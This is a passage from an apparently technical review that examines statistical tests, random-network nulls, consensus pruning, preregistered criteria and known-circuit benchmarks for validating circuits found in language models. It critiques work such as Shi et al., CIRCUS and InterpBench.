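Held-out prompts give a fairer score but do not show whether the score is good. Chi-square has a reference distribution for that purpose, and Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to provide something similar for circuits. They proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should outperform each other about equally often, with a tolerance of 40% to 60%.
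- Independence: after the researcher removes the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to those of the full network.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the researcher adds a random path to the circuit and removes one of its edges.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research, including two in transformers compiled from known programs.

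| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identifying an indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The results for the compiled transformers suggest that a true circuit can pass the tests. The two circuits in GPT-2 small, the last two in the table, failed all of them. Their failure on minimality mattered in practice, since Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

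A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because each test's null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A bad circuit can therefore pass if the researcher uses too few prompts. Suppose a circuit outperforms the network on 70% of prompts, well outside the tolerance. In a simple binomial version of the equivalence test, it would still pass about 89% of the time with 20 prompts and about 10% of the time with 200. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a bad circuit.

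The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, which is the same problem as reporting significance without effect sizes. A circuit that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass, while one that always scored 0.001 too low would fail.

The minimality test uses a Bonferroni correction because it checks many edges. In a forward search in SEM, this correction makes it harder to add an arrow, but here it makes the circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues start from the assumption that each edge belongs in the circuit, so a stricter threshold makes it harder to show that an edge is unnecessary. With the 10,000 comparison edges they used for GPT-2 small, the correction makes little difference. An edge counts as unnecessary if it outranks fewer than about 89% of the comparison edges, whether the researcher corrects for a thousand tests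 or for none.

Two less strict tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. To pass the first, a circuit must be more faithful than at least 96 of them, which is strong evidence that it would beat 90% of all such circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the network's edges. But even random circuits that large can be easy to beat, because they often lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 20 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%, the circuit will miss at least one of them 88% of the time.

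The second lenient test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one. Oddly, when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the whole of GPT-2 small did less damage on both tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation. They concluded that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

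Punzo and colleagues used random controls of the same kind on larger models. When each circuit had just enough edges to reach 85% faithfulness, random sets with the same number of edges scored about 86 to 94 percentage points lower. Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges brought faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models, while removing other sets of 20 had no comparable effect. They then deleted each circuit and searched again, but found no strong backup. This is useful evidence against a redundant mechanism, though a gradient-based search could overlook one.

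*CircuitKIT* includes matched baselines in the same software as thirteen discovery methods, so researchers have less excuse for omitting these controls. But random circuits are an imperfect comparison because they were not selected by a search. A search picks the best of many candidates, so the circuit it selects will tend to beat random circuits on the prompts used in the search, even if it fitted only noise. Testing on new prompts removes this advantage, and running the whole search on a network with nothing to find is another way to account for it.

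### Random networks as a null

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this approach. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

For a neural network, the equivalent of the dead salmon is a copy with the same architecture and random weights. The researcher applies the complete method to the trained network and to B random ones, and calculates

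p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 can be enough to give a result below 0.05. The method runs from the beginning on each random network, so the comparison accounts for the flexibility of the search as well as the final score.

The Dead Salmons paper tests the idea on probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews much better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

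The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. A review's words indicate a good deal about its sentiment, and a random layer preserves much of that. The comparison tests whether training has made the information easier to read than the architecture and input alone make it.

A third experiment separated the two contributions more carefully by keeping the trained word embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomizing only the layers above them. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. A comparison with guessing would have attributed information to the layers that was mostly in the embeddings.

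This null is most informative for methods that can fit almost anything, such as the flexible alignment maps, which scored 100% even on untrained Pythia models. It is a weak test for a circuit that identifies indirect objects, because a network with random weights cannot do the task at all and the circuit will easily beat it. The paper also suggests using partly trained networks, or networks with only one block randomized, which would make a closer comparison. None of these nulls would help choose between two circuits that both work in the trained network, since both would pass.

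### Keeping what survives every setting

When different settings give different circuits, a researcher can choose to report only the edges that all the circuits share. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this with attribution graphs, which describe how a network handled one prompt. The nodes are features learned by a simplified stand-in for the network, and the edges show how strongly one feature directly affects another. The full graph is too large to read, so researchers prune it with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges.

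Parekh pruned each graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds and kept the edges that survived every time. If each pair is stricter than the last on both thresholds, the surviving edges are just those of the strictest pair. Parekh therefore combined a strict node threshold with a lenient edge threshold, and the reverse.

The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. To judge them, Parekh compared their total edge weight with that of two other sets of the same size, one containing the most influential edges and one chosen at random from all the surviving edges.

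| Model | Settings | Share of total weight kept | Beat most influential edges | Beat random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 82% | 30 of 50 prompts | 20 of 50 |
| | 9 | 81% | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 88% | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| | 9 | 89% | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With five settings on Gemma, the consensus beat random edges on only 20 of 50 prompts. With nine settings it did better, but the best single setting for each prompt, chosen afterwards, would have beaten the consensus on 44 of 50. Edge weight is also a property of the graph rather than a causal effect in the network.

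A patching test on 20 prompts was more encouraging. Parekh transferred activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The consensus nodes moved it by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes that had survived at least once. This supports the claim that the consensus nodes matter.

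The method protects against an unlucky choice of threshold and little else. All nine views come from one attribution graph of one prompt, so an error in that graph appears in all of them. Stability selection, the statistical procedure that inspired the method, repeats the analysis on different subsamples of the data and can limit false discoveries under certain assumptions. Parekh notes that this guarantee does not carry over to the method. Repeating the search on resampled prompts, as Méloux and colleagues did for their 0.8 guideline, is closer to stability selection.

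Consensus can also discard too many edges, as it did when Makou and colleagues kept only those found in all five of their conditions. Researchers who use a consensus circuit should therefore check that it still performs the task and report how often each rejected edge appeared.

### Pass marks set in advance

If a researcher tries several of the remedies described so far and reports only the most flattering result, the remedies can become part of the search. One protection is to decide beforehand what would count as success. Mahale registered decision rules before the main comparison of analysis settings, and Kadu and colleagues did so for a replication.

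In an exploratory study of the indirect-object circuit, Kadu and colleagues tested whether changing one of the heads that steer a name-copying head alters the copying head's effect on the model's output. In a typical run, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its usual size. They set the copying head's output themselves, so the test did not cover how the steering heads change what it copies.

The replication used 24 prompts from eight previously untried templates. The registered criteria required the typical change to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the head's effect. All eight templates met both criteria. The limits were fairly generous, because 0.10 logits is more than ten times the change in the exploratory study, and 1% of the range is about 6% of the head's usual effect.

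A third criterion was a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task. It was inconclusive because most of the changes for those heads were too close to numerical noise to measure. The finding met the other two criteria, but Kadu and colleagues had registered a rule that every criterion must pass, so they still describe it as exploratory. Without that rule, it would have been easy to leave out the third criterion and report only the two successes.

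They also report two registered predictions that failed in other experiments. One was that a circuit found with one type of intervention would lose faithfulness under another, in both directions. The failure does not prove that circuits transfer safely, but it means that this loss of faithfulness is a plausible worry rather than an established result.

A pass mark is useful only if the explanation could miss it. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four before analysing a small transformer trained to keep track of nested brackets:

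| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Result for the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's outputs with the correct algorithm's | Divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Weights with those of the proposed explanation | Squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted with measured effects of patching | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted with measured effects of ablation | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

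McCann built the explanation from the network's own weights, so the weights were bound to match. The predictions came from integrated gradients along the same change the experiment made, so they reproduce the measured effects apart from rounding. McCann acknowledges that these passes only check the calculations. When the explanation had to predict effects in copies of the network trained from other random starts, all three marks became real tests and the explanation failed them, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.69.

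The strict marks did reveal a problem with attribution patching, a popular shortcut that McCann had planned to use to predict the effects. In five trained networks, the correlation between its predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and it was negative in three. On Pythia-70m the correlation was 0.05, though that figure is based on only six blocks. Anyone who ranks edges with attribution patching could run the same check on a sample of edges before trusting the ranking.

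MacCallum and colleagues advise researchers to state rival models in advance. This advice is more powerful with networks, because the researcher can look for an experiment where the models predict different results. In the example of two heads, writing down both formulas shows immediately that only a joint patch will distinguish them, and a researcher with just one formula would have no particular reason to try it.

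### Reporting assumptions and attempts

Readers can judge a circuit claim only if they know what it assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list three assumptions behind activation patching: that the circuit includes every causal pathway for the behaviour, that patching does not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and that the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest. They argue that researchers often report a high faithfulness or alignment score instead of stating their assumptions. The score describes what happened under the intervention, but readers need the assumptions to see why that result supports one mechanism over another.

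They propose that each paper state whether it makes a causal claim, name the strategy that supports it, number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the second assumption would have prompted readers in 2022 to ask about dormant pathways, a year before Makelov and colleagues raised the issue for learned subspaces.

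Lin and Liu audited the literature to show the need for this. By their count, none of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a dedicated section on identification assumptions. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. Their smaller audit is better evidence because the main texts were searched. None of its ten papers had such a section, though six discussed some assumptions. One person coded those ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately rather than at random.

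The other counts are less certain. Of the 30 papers, 19 treated a validation score as causal support under a strict rule and 26 did under a lenient one. Two coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but it could equally mean that the coding rules were unclear or that abstracts contain too little information to judge.

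Their list also barely covers how many things the researcher tried, which matters as much for a circuit as for a structural equation model. Kadu and colleagues cover part of this in a checklist, where they ask researchers to record whether they chose each hypothesis, measure and criterion before or after looking at the data, and to report the range of every intervention.

One of their own results shows why the range matters. In 105 of 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse than single patching at testing at least one hypothesis. The single patches had extended beyond the two original activations, in either direction, by up to half the distance between them, while the joint patches had used only the second activation. When they repeated the joint patches over the same range, the number of such runs fell to 9. Reporting the ranges would have let a reader spot the mistake, though it would not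 have prevented it.

### Networks with known circuits

The nearest equivalent to SEM's simulation studies is testing on a network whose circuit the researcher knows. The tool Tracr produces such networks by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. These networks are unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and the program uses only a small part of the network.

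To make the test more realistic, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained ordinary transformers to carry out known algorithms in chosen components. Earlier training of this kind swapped those components' activations between inputs and rewarded the network for giving the answer the algorithm predicted. This was not enough because the other components could still affect the output.

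A network can score perfectly on interchange interventions even if components outside the intended circuit can affect its output. Suppose that component h computes the intended output, but the network outputs h + u − v, where u and v are other components that always have equal values. Every swap of h gives the predicted answer, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%, but swapping u alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change caused by swapping a component outside the intended circuit. Their collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

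Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC separated true edges from false ones better than a method that learns a mask over components (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen score from the masking method about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, based mainly on hand-built circuits, had not found a clear difference between these methods, so knowing the true circuits made the test more sensitive. Integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that the two are equally good on these tasks, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality.

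Plain attribution patching did poorly, possibly because each network was trained until it passed every swap. This training left very small gradients, which handicap methods that rely on the gradient at a single point. The methods may therefore rank differently on networks trained in the usual way.

Miller and colleagues showed that recovery can be perfect in fully compiled networks, but no method achieved perfect recovery in the trained network that Mueller and colleagues used.

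Mueller et al. and Gupta et al. both measure recovery by the area under the ROC curve, which is not comparable with the success rates from SEM, where a search succeeded only if it found the whole true model. In a network with 10 true edges and 1,000 false ones, even an area of 0.95 means the average true edge ranks below about 50 false ones, so no cutoff would be likely to return exactly the true circuit. Reporting how often a search recovers every true edge, and how many false ones it adds, would make the comparison with TETRAD II and LISREL much easier.

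Gupta and colleagues present several signs that their networks resemble ordinary ones. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary network. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected, the change in their networks' accuracy was closer to the change in ordinarily trained networks than the change in compiled networks was. But when they set activations to zero (zero ablation), components outside the known circuit sometimes affected the output. They suggest that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, although zero ablation is also widely regarded as unreliable.

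The networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model. Success on them is less informative, partly because the penalty used in training stops the networks from depending on anything outside the intended circuit. This makes the circuits known, but it also removes the backup routes that make circuits in GPT-2 small hard to identify.
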